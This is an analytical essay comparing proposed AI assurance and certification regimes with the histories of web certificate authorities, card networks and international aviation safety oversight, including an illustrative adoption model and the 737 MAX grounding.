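# Could AI Assurance Infrastructure Spread Like Web Encryption Standards?

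## What trust infrastructure is and how it can spread without a treaty

Trust infrastructure is a set of shared standards, checkers and records that lets a party rely on a stranger's claim without investigating it. When someone in Beijing opens a shopping site, their browser receives a small file called a certificate, checks it within milliseconds, and shows a warning if the check fails. No treaty requires the browser to do this or specifies where a Chinese site must get its certificate. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, tested sites under China's .cn domain through a server in Beijing and found that foreign certificate issuers, especially American ones, accounted for a dominant share.

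Card payments and civil aviation rely on similar arrangements. A shop takes a card from a bank it has never dealt with, and an airport admits an aircraft that inspectors in another country passed as safe. Since 2018, companies, standards bodies and governments have tried to build something similar for artificial intelligence. Part of that work is called AI assurance, meaning evidence from testing, audit or certification that an AI system or its developer meets a stated requirement. Whether it can spread as web certificates did depends on how much the older systems spread through participants' self-interest and how much they needed a treaty, a law or a company powerful enough to shut people out.

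### The parts of a trust system

Trust infrastructure needs four parts: a standard that a claim must meet, a checker who compares the claim with the standard, a mark showing that the claim passed, and a party that acts on the mark by admitting those who have it or turning away those who don't. On the web, the standard is a set of rules for certificates, the checker is a certificate authority (CA), and the mark is the certificate that the CA signs. The party that acts on the mark is the browser maker, whose software warns users about sites that fail the check or blocks access to them. Without these measures, a site would lose nothing by failing.

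Proposals for AI tend to be clearest about what the standard is and who checks it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, describes three layers: regulation sets a legal floor, standards turn it into technical specifications, and certifiers check systems against those specifications. The paper relies on market pressure for much of the rest, arguing that the market will reward trustworthy systems once buyers can see and compare them. That may happen, but market pressure is weaker than a browser blocking pages that don't meet its security requirements.

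The organizations that issue certificates also have to be checked, particularly when they are in different countries. Two existing international networks of accreditation bodies, IAF and ILAC, let a certificate from one country count in another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that both would have to extend their work to AI.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The browser's check uses mathematics from the 1970s. A website generates two mathematically related long numbers, a public key that it publishes and a private key that it keeps secret. Nobody with today's technology can work out the private key from the public one, though quantum computers could change that. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the private key will unscramble, so two strangers can communicate in secret without first meeting to agree on a code.

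The same pair of keys makes digital signatures possible. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the document and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that the document has not changed since, even by a comma.

But a thief could publish a public key and claim it belongs to the bank. Certificates guard against this. A certificate is a signed statement that links a name, such as a web domain, to a public key.

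1. The owner of a site asks a CA for a certificate and shows that they control the domain, for instance by placing a file of the CA's choosing on the site.
2. The CA signs a certificate containing the domain name, the site's public key and an expiry date.
3. When a visitor connects, the site sends the certificate. The browser checks the CA's signature using the CA's own public key, which the browser maker installed in advance as part of a list of trusted CAs called a root store. Usually a CA on the list has vouched for an intermediate authority, and the software follows the chain of signatures upward until it reaches the list.
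4. The site proves that it holds the matching private key, and the encrypted connection begins.

Human judgement comes in beforehand, when somebody decides which CAs belong on the list. The check itself involves none, and at the scale of the internet it couldn't. Mueller notes that trust based on knowing one's correspondents may not scale even within a single large organisation.

### Routes of spread

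Engineers have long thought about adoption, mostly because so many of their security improvements were not adopted. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a review of case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical direction, concluded that a protocol (a shared set of rules for exchanging data) succeeds most easily when the people who have to install and manage it also benefit from it. It also helps a great deal if the first adopter gains something without anyone else having to change what they do. Trust infrastructure often meets neither condition. For example, a website pays for a certificate, but much of the protection goes to its visitors.

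A network effect, the rise in a standard's value to each user as more others use it, can make up for a weak start. The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, spread this way despite competition in the 1980s from OSI, which had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large vendors including IBM. TCP/IP had working software and a growing number of users. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that by the early 1990s many of the committees writing OSI standards were organizing their own work by email over TCP/IP, and the American and European mandates for OSI faded. But network effects also protect whatever standard is already in use, even if it is insecure. IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still serves only about half of internet users.

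That kind of deadlock can be broken by a gatekeeper, a party that can deny access to a market or network to anyone who fails a check. The main examples here are browser makers and card networks. The internet's naming system provides a rough test of how much this power matters. DNSSEC is a security extension that adds signatures to the directory translating names such as example.com into numerical addresses. In 2014, ICANN, the nonprofit that runs the top of the directory, began requiring DNSSEC for every new generic top-level domain it licensed (the last part of a name, like .com). By Mueller's figures, 96% of generic top-level domains now have it. One level down, where ICANN sets no such condition, the share is 4.7% of 209 million names. The comparison isn't clean, because top-level domains are few and have professional operators, and Mueller attributes the slow uptake at the lower level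 to cost and complexity, but the rates still differ twentyfold within one system using the same technology.

Liability affects the same decision financially. A liability shift is a rule that moves the cost of a loss to the party that did not adopt the safer method, and an insurer can do something similar by charging that party more or refusing to cover it. Neither needs a statute. The first commercial CAs found they could divide up the risk through click-through contracts that bound both the sites that bought certificates and the people who relied on them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes a comparable motive among AI companies, saying they view certification as a way to reduce their exposure to liability, enter foreign markets and avoid repeating compliance work in each country. These are reasons a firm might give for certifying, but they don't show how much it would save.

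A large buyer can act as a gatekeeper through procurement, by making the mark a condition of sale. Governments can do this without regulating anyone, and they can also apply a standard to themselves, as the United States did when it required all federal websites to support encrypted connections by the end of 2016. Very large organisations can get much of the benefit of a shared standard from using it internally. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, as Ozment and Schechter (2006) note in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, and outsiders then had a reason to buy one too.

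Regulation can also spread between countries. Usually, a big market sets a rule, exporters comply so they can sell there, and other governments copy a rule their companies already follow. Legislators sometimes copy a small market too, if it moves first. In March 1995 Utah passed a law that put a state agency at the top of a licensing system for CAs. Nearly a dozen American states considered bills based on it and three passed one. Malaysia enacted a similar law, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the European Union considered doing so. The idea spread quickly, but it had little effect on who came to run web certificates, because private companies had built the business before the laws could shape it. The number of countries with a statute can therefore be a poor measure of how far a trust system has spread.

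The last route is a treaty, in which states promise one another to apply a standard or accept one another's checks. Treaties and private standard-setting are often combined. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises a study of three private rule-making bodies by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews. Two of the bodies, ISO and IEC, accounted for 85% of all international standards for manufactured goods. States played little part in writing the rules, but governments had written a preference for such rules into the World Trade Organization's treaty, agreements among the G-7 and G-20 countries, and many national laws. A private product standard may therefore owe much of its reach to a treaty that never mentions it by name. The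 browser in Beijing is a clearer example of spread without a treaty than most product standards are.

Büthe and Mattli also found that a country's influence in these bodies depended on whether its industries learned of the agenda early and took a common position, not on its economic power. This favoured American interests in accounting rules and European interests in product standards. AI standards probably won't be neutral either, even though engineers write them.

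### A model of adoption

Most of these routes come down to changing one calculation. In a simplified version of the model that Ozment and Schechter use, a firm adopts a standard when

b + v·x + p > c

where b is the benefit the firm gets even if nobody else adopts, x is the share of firms already using the standard, v·x is the benefit that comes from those others, p is the penalty for lacking the standard (a fine, a lost customer, a browser warning), and c is the cost of adopting. Rearranged, adoption pays once x exceeds (c − b − p)/v. That share is the tipping point. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any real standard.

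| Situation (b = 20, v = 120) | Penalty p | Cost c | Adoption pays when x is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 100 | 67% |
| Penalty added | 40 | 100 | 33% |
| Cost halved | 0 | 50 | 25% |
| Penalty added and cost halved | 40 | 50 | no minimum: it pays at x = 0 |

In the first row, each firm would get 140 for a cost of 100 if all of them adopted the standard, but the first firm to adopt gets only 20 for the same cost. So nobody moves, and a standard that would benefit everyone can sit unused for decades. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, observes that the natural incentive in such cases is to delay. In the last row, the two measures together remove the deadlock, which neither does alone, at least with these numbers.

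Real firms differ in how much they gain from adopting, and this matters more than the simple threshold suggests. Suppose a tenth of firms are banks with a private benefit of 110, and the rest have a private benefit of 20. The banks adopt at once, which raises everyone else's benefit by 12, to 32. That is far below the 100 needed to adopt, so the standard stops at the banks. It would spread further only if an intermediate group had a private benefit above 88, because that group would then adopt and raise the benefit for the next group.

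Something like this happened to HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, and merchants and banks complied. The mandate worked on the firms it covered but did not tip the others. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 server certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. Bucknall and colleagues credit the later spread of HTTPS to free and simple certificates, browser warnings on unencrypted sites and the American federal requirement. In the model, these changes lowered c, raised p and increased x, respectively. They came within a few years of one another, so we cannot tell from this episode how much each one contributed.

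Authentication, meaning proof of who sent something, has a difficulty that the basic formula leaves out. Suppose Bob can verify signed email and gets an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Bob can accept unsigned mail and lose most of the protection, or reject it and lose contact with everyone who hasn't adopted signatures yet. The model can include this difficulty as a cost of d·(1 − x), which shrinks as others join. With d = 60 and no penalty, the tipping point rises from 67% to 78%. Ozment and Schechter suggest a reliable record of who has adopted signatures, so that Bob knows when a missing one should worry him. Labels on AI-made images have the same problem, because a picture with no label could have come from anywhere.

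The choice of a straight-line term, v·x, also assumes that the hundredth user adds as much value as the second. Ozment and Schechter preferred a curve on which early joiners add more than late ones, which lowers the tipping point if the value at full adoption is the same. Nobody has good estimates of b or v for AI standards, and Thaler warns that wishful thinking has distorted past analyses of other people's incentives. The model is therefore useful for asking which term a policy changes, but not for predicting a date.

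### Coordination and cooperation

The model so far covers only coordination, where each side gains by matching the other. Once most websites and browsers use one certificate format, no site gains by secretly using a different one, because browsers couldn't read it. Before then, fear of moving first holds people back, and an organiser with no power to punish anyone can be enough to overcome it. Large internet companies worried that switching on IPv6 might break their service for some users and send those users to competitors. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, got them to switch it on together, and Thaler credits it with much of the success of World IPv6 Launch. In an earlier one-day trial, the plan was to switch everything back at the end of the day, but some participants found no problems and left IPv6 on.

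Cooperation is harder because each side gains from the agreement but would gain still more by secretly breaking it while the other complies. Two rival states that promise to limit the computing power they use to train AI models face this problem. Wide adoption does not help, because the value of cheating is often greatest when everyone else keeps their word. Compliance depends instead on the chance of getting caught. If cheating brings a gain of 50 and exposure brings a loss of 200 (again, invented numbers), cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of detection exceeds 25%. Below that, a treaty can fail even if every state has signed it.

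Trust systems usually involve both coordination and cooperation. CAs have to coordinate on a certificate format, but doing identity checks properly requires cooperation, because a CA that skips them saves money and its certificates look just like everyone else's. A precedent for successful coordination is therefore only limited evidence that cooperation will succeed, and people who draw the most hopeful analogies between AI agreements and internet standards tend to conflate the two.

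### Identity and conduct

A certificate proves identity only in a narrow sense. The most common type shows that a key belongs to a domain, but not who runs the site or whether they are honest. Many people wanted the free CA Let's Encrypt to refuse certificates to phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. Before the service opened to the public, Josh Aas, the head of the nonprofit behind it, objected in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015) that a CA cannot watch what a site does after the certificate is issued, and that an attacker turned down by a careful CA will go to a careless one. Refusing certificates therefore protects users only as well as the least careful trusted CA does. Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for a few years, and stopped in January 2019.

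Browsers displayed a padlock next to the address of an encrypted site, and many people took it to mean that the site was safe. According to the security company Bitdefender, Google's research in 2021 found that only 11% of Chrome users understood the symbol correctly. Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon in 2023. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) collected 67,502 scans of websites, about half of them phishing pages reported in 2026. It notes that phishing pages now routinely use valid certificates, often free ones. The criminals really do control those domains, so the certificates don't mean that the CAs did their job badly. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026), which examined Danish web addresses, reports that no single feature of a certificate or domain reliably separates phishing from honest sites.

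The two kinds of proof also take very different amounts of work. A computer can check in seconds whether someone controls a domain, and the answer is yes or no. Judging conduct means observing behaviour over time, deciding what counts as bad, and doing it again when the behaviour changes. Most of what people want from AI assurance is proof of conduct. A signature on an AI model can show which company released it and that nobody has altered the file, but not whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

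### Six questions for each case

These distinctions give six questions to put to any trust system, old or new.

1. Who gains at once? This is the b in the model. If the first adopters gain nothing until others follow, something else has to carry them to the tipping point.
2. How cheap and automatic is the check? A certificate check costs almost nothing and needs no expert. An audit may need months and a team.
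3. Who can refuse access? The penalty p is real only if some party can turn away those who fail and is willing to bear the complaints.
4. Who pays for failure? A checker or developer who bears none of the loss has little reason to be careful.
5. Is failure visible? A crashed aircraft is hard to hide. A CA that issues a false certificate, or a state that breaks a promise about AI training, may go unnoticed for years.
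6. What secrets does the check expose? A browser needs only a domain name and a public key, both of which are public anyway. Checking an AI model may require access to its internal parameters, its training data or the computers that run it, which companies and governments guard closely.

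## Aviation since 1944: a treaty first, private checks later

Civil aviation is the only one of the three older systems that began with a treaty. Governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago on 7 December 1944, and it took effect in April 1947, after 26 had ratified it. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970. The Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

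### What the Chicago Convention requires

Three articles of the treaty matter most here (FCDO 1953, the British foreign ministry's edition). Under Article 33, a member state must accept a foreign aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences if the country of registration issued them under requirements at least as strict as an international minimum. Under Article 37, ICAO sets that minimum. Its governing council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. Under Article 38, a state may depart from a standard, but it must tell ICAO at once, and ICAO must tell the other member states.

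If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list every shortfall, and it may enter another country only with that country's permission. If a state meets the minimum standards, all the other states recognize its certificates on the basis of one set of inspections. Without a common treaty, 193 states would need 18,528 two-country agreements (193 × 192 ÷ 2) to achieve the same thing.

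The Convention gives ICAO very little power to enforce this. The council reports violations to the member states and, if the violations continue, to the assembly of all members. The two penalties are that members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling by the council or a court, and that a state in default loses its vote. Both penalties arise from formal disputes between states, so they are of little use against a country that has too few inspectors.

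### Audits without penalties

For decades ICAO had no systematic way to check whether its members applied the standards. It began its audit programme in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its teams, which include experts on loan from member states, examine a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. ICAO required every member to host at least one audit in the 2005–2010 cycle. By January 2025 it had audited 187 states, which by its own figures are responsible for overseeing 99% of international air traffic.

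The auditors work through a list of questions (790 in the 2020 edition), and a state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives a global average of 68.67%, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. States score higher on having aviation legislation (78.3%) than on surveillance of the companies they have licensed (63.1%) or on getting known safety problems fixed (57.1%).

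The duty to report differences works poorly too. Only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying where they depart from the standards and notifying ICAO. A country that has reported no differences may comply fully or may never have checked, the same problem Bob had with unsigned email.

Repeat audits don't show steady improvement either. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39 (44%), by an average of 15.34 points. ICAO attributes the average net gain of about five points to the programme, and it may be right. But it has no power to ground the airlines of a state whose score falls.

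### Who refuses what to whom

Other parties have that power, or something close to it, and most of them acquired or started using it long after 1944.

| Check | Who refuses | What they refuse | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US country rating | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New services to the United States and ticket-sharing with US airlines | All airlines from a country with a failing authority |
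| EU Air Safety List | European Commission | Some or all flights into the EU | Named airlines, or all airlines from a country |
| Airworthiness validation | The importing country's authority | Approval of a foreign aircraft design | The manufacturer, and airlines wanting to register the aircraft there |
| Airline safety audit | The International Air Transport Association (IATA) and partner airlines | Membership and ticket-sharing | Airlines that fail or avoid the audit |
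| Equipment specifications | Airlines and regulators | Orders and approvals | Makers of cockpit electronics |
| Insurance policy | Insurers | Cover, or payment of a claim | Airlines that break airworthiness rules |
| Aircraft lease | Leasing companies | Continued use of the aircraft | Airlines that neglect maintenance or its records |

After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began rating whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page states that the program rates a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not individual airlines. A notice in the Federal Register (2000) described three grades. Airlines from middle-grade countries could keep their existing US services but not expand them, and airlines from the lowest grade could not start any. The FAA then merged the grades into a pass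 (Category 1) and a fail (Category 2). In the April 2025 table, published as FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), China passes and Bangladesh fails.

A downgrade is milder than a ban. When Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held since 1996, its airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2019. The commercial damage comes largely from the loss of codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number. US carriers must suspend these at once. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation conceded that the United States has no direct authority over foreign airlines or their governments, but credited the ratings with raising the standing of more than 100 countries. AIN's *U.S. Safety Ratings of Foreign Countries Are Meaningless*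 (2012) objects that passengers can learn almost nothing from a country's grade about the airline they are about to board. That objection is fair, but the grade puts pressure on governments even if passengers don't read it.

Europe went further after a run of crashes in the early 2000s killed European citizens on foreign airlines. Investigators found inadequate oversight in every case, and the EU responded with a 2005 regulation creating a public list of banned airlines (Pierobon, 2016). The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) attributes 100 of the 129 listings in December 2024 to weak government oversight in 15 countries. The Commission admits that when it bans all of a country's airlines, it may not know the details of each one. The list had 154 airlines in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026).

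The list also influences customers, including those who never read it. Only 12% of Europeans said they checked the list before flying, but just 8% said they would still book with a listed airline, according to a survey that the Commission published with the June 2026 update (reproduced in Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*). The same update removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines in recognition of the country's progress over 20 years, so improvement under this pressure can be very slow.

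Bilateral airworthiness agreements fill a gap in the treaty. Article 33 covers visiting foreign aircraft, but a country must be satisfied with a foreign-built model's design and issue its own certificate before registering it. Under agreements such as the one between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the importing authority examines new or unusual features and relies on the authority that first certified the design for the rest. Boeing needs EU approval to sell in Europe, as does China's airliner maker, and Airbus needs US approval to sell in the United States, so the US and the EU each have an exporter to protect.

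The private checks grew out of commercial relationships. Delta suspended its codeshare with Korean Air in April 1999, after a series of Korean Air crashes, and Korean Air later hired a former Delta executive to run its flight operations. As codeshares multiplied, airlines were repeatedly auditing the same partners. In 2003 IATA, the airlines' trade association, introduced a single shared audit called IOSA and made it a condition of membership. By December 2024, according to IATA (2024), the registry listed 440 airlines and the audit covered 916 standards. Of those airlines, 102 were not IATA members, so they did not join to avoid expulsion. Access to partners was probably a bigger reason, because American, European and Chinese regulators all use the audit in approving foreign codeshare airlines.

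Industry committees needed even less compulsion. American airlines founded ARINC, a company to run their radio communications, in 1929. Its committees later specified the dimensions, connectors and data formats of cockpit electronics, so airlines could replace one maker's unit with another's. ACARS, its system for sending text messages between aircraft and the ground, entered service in 1978. These standards mostly solved coordination problems, and airlines gained bargaining power from their first purchase. Where safety is at stake, as with flight software, regulators accept standards from similar committees as one way of showing compliance.

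Insurers and lessors mostly reinforce rules that others wrote. Standard insurance policies in the London market require an airline to obey the airworthiness orders of the competent authority, usually its own government's. Lessors, who own about half the world's airliners, are more demanding. They typically want maintenance and records that the American or European authority would accept, because otherwise the aircraft is hard to lease to the next airline. Their threat to repossess an aircraft depends on local courts and on another treaty, the Cape Town Convention of 2001, and that threat failed on a large scale in Russia after 2022.

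Aviation's checks are slow, including the routine paperwork. According to IATA's *Aviation Security Trust Framework* (2025), airlines and authorities still exchange security programmes on paper and by email. The paper proposes digitally signed credentials instead.

### Whether the checks reduced accidents

Flying has become far safer since the 1990s, but it is hard to say how much the audits and ratings contributed. The best evidence would follow airlines or countries before and after a check and compare them with similar ones that were not checked. The figures the programmes cite do not come from such comparisons.

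IATA (2023) reports 1.40 accidents per million flights since 2005 for airlines on the IOSA registry, and 3.49 for other airlines. In 2022, the rates were 0.70 and 2.82. *IOSA Pays Off* (Darby, 2011) cites an earlier IATA figure that registered airlines had a 53% lower accident rate in 2010. IATA attributes the gap to its standards, but airlines that join tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and stricter governments, and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. A single year's rate also depends on a handful of accidents.

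In 2022, IATA began tailoring its audits to each airline's risks. The first hundred or so tailored audits found twice as many failings on average as the older ones, while covering fewer standards. Some of the increase must come from checking where failings are most likely, but it still suggests that auditors had been missing problems at airlines that passed.

*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare and clustered events, to relate countries' compliance with ICAO standards to their fatality rates. It found a relationship, as well as associations with national income and population. A rich country can afford both inspectors and modern radar, so a correlation across countries can't show how a poor country's fatality rate would change if it raised its audit score and changed nothing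 else.

ICAO's own evidence is a chart that applies the lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999 to the growing traffic of later years and compares the projection with the accidents that occurred. The chart has no control group, and aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same period. ICAO credits technology and other measures alongside its audits. The European Commission's review of its airline list called it "a success story from every angle", but the Commission runs the list. *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010) reports that the review also recommended using the list in wider international cooperation.

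A ban can protect passengers by keeping dangerous airlines away from them, even if no airline improves. That seems the more defensible claim about the EU list. These studies do not establish whether exclusion also makes domestic flights in the excluded country safer.

### Why airlines share their failures

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended into a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

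The United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

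Airlines have their own reasons to take part in such schemes. They fly the same aircraft types into the same airports, so they can learn from competitors' near misses, and one airline's crash frightens other airlines' passengers too. The reports reveal little of commercial value. IATA's data-sharing programmes now include 252 airlines, 78 of them outside the IOSA registry. But these motives weren't enough at the start. Nguyen notes in *Assuring Intelligence* that American carriers initially opposed reporting requirements, and that the protection that made people willing to admit mistakes came from a government agency.

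An annex to the Chicago Convention covers crashes. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may send representatives. The investigation aims to prevent another accident and leaves blame to the courts. According to ICAO, only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and 41% have measures to keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones. The rest rely a good deal on the foreign representatives.

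### The 737 MAX and the end of automatic deference

For most of the jet age, other authorities largely accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and Europe approved it soon afterwards. The aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing employees had done much of the assessment on the FAA's behalf, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become during development. MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

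China, whose airlines flew roughly a quarter of the fleet, grounded the MAX the next morning. The FAA issued a notice that day supporting the aircraft's continued operation. On 12 March, as Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU banned the MAX from their airspace, the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no other authority had given it data that would justify doing so. Canada banned it on 13 March, citing satellite tracking that suggested a similarity between the two flights. The United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

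| Authority | Stopped MAX flights | Cleared the aircraft to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 (passenger flights resumed in January 2023) |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The first authorities to act relied on the publicly known fact that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months, without proof that the crashes shared a cause. Each authority controlled its own airspace, so it could act without a vote at ICAO.

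Returning the aircraft to service took longer because other regulators now wanted to check it themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the FAA that it would not delegate approval of the design changes and would carry out its own broader review, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft. Canada and the EU both added a procedure, which the FAA had not required, for silencing a distracting stall warning. A panel that the FAA convened, with members from nine other authorities including China's, criticised how the FAA had handled MCAS. In December 2020, a US law tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers.

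The change extended beyond the MAX. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would do more independent review of American projects. That same month Boeing announced a $6.5 billion charge on its next large airliner, the 777X, citing causes that included stricter expectations from regulators around the world and weak demand during the pandemic. Yet no country left the Convention or cancelled its agreement with the United States over the affair. Other countries kept relying on the FAA for routine work and checked for themselves the parts they no longer trusted.

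Investigation worked less well. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, left out comments from American investigators, who thought it had neglected the crew's performance. The Americans published their comments separately.

### What needed the treaty

States had the power to refuse before Chicago. They had claimed control of their airspace, and a convention signed in Paris in 1919 had recognised it. Chicago limited that power and set a common test for using it. The FAA and the European Commission both justify their exclusions by ICAO's standards, so an excluded government can see what it has to fix and cannot as easily dismiss the decision as protectionism. Two large markets applying only their own rules could still have forced many exporters to comply, but rivals would have had less reason to accept the decisions and more reason to retaliate. It is also hard to imagine mutual recognition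 among nearly 200 states, or the right to join a crash investigation in another country, without a treaty.

Shared equipment specifications did not need a treaty because buyers benefited immediately. Confidential reporting needed a promise from a national regulator. The IATA audit spread by contract, but many of its standards build on ICAO's, and its value to airlines depends partly on regulators accepting it.

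Nguyen, who argues that AI assurance could give the United States a similar advantage, writes that foreign carriers adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners demanded them, but cites no evidence. The Korean Air case supports the part about partners, and lease terms show that aircraft owners asked for American or European maintenance standards. Airlines that bought Boeings also got aircraft designed to American engineering rules. But the FAA rates countries on whether their aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards rather than American ones, and the usual insurance wording refers airlines to their own regulators. Partners and lessors did spread safer practice, but governments had already agreed on a minimum standard and could close their airports to airlines that didn't meet it.

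## Web certificates, 1988 to 2010: state plans give way to browser makers

Many of the engineers and officials who began designing digital certificates in the 1980s expected governments to be in charge, as they already were in aviation and, in most countries, in telephones. By the late 1990s, browser makers were deciding which certificate authorities (CAs) the public would trust. Mueller argues that private companies and engineers supplanted states in this role. The older sources behind that history broadly support this account, but they suggest that governments tried less hard to take on the role than "supplanted" implies.

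### National certificate plans

Web certificates use a format called X.509. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the treaty organisation through which governments coordinate telephone networks, approved the first version in 1988 after working on it with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. X.509 was part of X.500, a plan for a worldwide electronic directory that national telephone companies would run. Each entry's name listed the country first, then the organisation, then the person. A national CA would sit at the top of each country's branch of the directory.

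The directory never grew large enough to support this. In 1993 the X.500 trials had little more than a million entries and hardly any software, while the internet's naming system covered about 1.5 million host computers and served millions of email users.

Internet engineers had their own plans to protect email with certificates. Their 1989 proposal gave a central role to RSA Data Security, which licensed the leading public-key method and would charge each organisation $25 every two years. A 1993 revision proposed a single worldwide root (the CA at the top of a chain, which no other CA vouches for) under the Internet Society, but nobody built it. Stephen Kent, the revision's author, said the Society got stuck almost entirely on liability (Messmer, 1994, *Gov't eyes plans for a public-key infrastructure*).

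The fullest American plan came from MITRE, a research contractor working for NIST, the federal standards agency. MITRE's *Public Key Infrastructure Study* (Berkovits, Chokhani and colleagues, 1994) proposed a four-layer national hierarchy.

| Layer | Job | Suggested operators |
|---|---|---|
| Policy approving authority | Set national policy and act as the national root | A committee drawn from bodies such as the Federal Reserve Board, the Postal Service, the National Security Agency and trade groups |
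| Policy certification authority | Set the rules for one department or sector and certify its CAs | Federal departments; outside government, banks and telephone companies |
| Certification authority | Issue certificates to users | Agencies within departments; outside government, the Postal Service, banks and telephone companies |
| Registration authority | Confirm who the user is | Offices that issue staff badges; private employers |

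The study considered connecting countries through a single global root or through cross-certification, in which two national roots each sign a certificate for the other's key. The authors thought a global root would be neater but expected international politics to favour cross-certification. Chokhani suggested in a separate article that a United Nations agency could manage the global root. If every pair of countries had cross-certified, the number of arrangements would have grown roughly with the square of the number of countries, as with bilateral aviation agreements.

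Cost estimates differed enormously. The study's summary gives about $9.5 million to start the system and $16.2 million a year to run it. Messmer, reporting on the same study, gives $1 billion to start it and perhaps $2 billion a year to manage the lists of cancelled certificates. The study estimated costs for several scenarios, so the two sets may not describe the same system.

Liability was at least as difficult. A federal CA could claim sovereign immunity, which protects a government from lawsuits, but Berkovits and colleagues warned that private users would then be reluctant to rely on the CA. They proposed that a CA should owe nothing in damages if it followed its published policies, and only a limited amount if it didn't.

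Some companies wanted the government to go ahead anyway. Brian O'Higgins of Northern Telecom, a telephone equipment maker, told Messmer that issuing certificates inside one company was easy, and that a government system would help with transactions between companies.

But the hierarchy was a contractor's advice, and NIST's *Computer Security Resource Clearinghouse WWW Server* page noted that such reports "do not constitute government positions". Burr, a NIST staff member, thought that American commerce might well end up with a loose collection of CAs, and in *An X.509v3 Based Public-key Infrastructure for the Federal Government* he expected central control only over the government's own system. Mueller also quotes the law professor Michael Froomkin on a government root, which Mueller describes as a common solution. Froomkin's *The Essential Role of Trusted Third Parties in Electronic Commerce*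 (1996) calls it only "one solution" and adds that it was too early to know which model would win.

### Utah's law and government access to keys

Utah's Digital Signature Act of March 1995 put a state agency at the top of the certificate system. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains that licences were voluntary and unlicensed CAs could operate in the state. The drafters wanted the agency to issue just enough certificates to get a mostly private industry started. *Government Technology* quoted a Utah official as saying that the private sector would build the system and the government would "only lightly regulate it".

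A licence limited a CA's liability for a faulty certificate to a sum stated in the certificate, but a customer who carelessly lost control of a private key faced unlimited liability. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* notes that consumers who carelessly disclosed a credit card number generally owed no more than $50. No CA had qualified for the law's protection when Froomkin was writing in 1996, despite these favourable terms.

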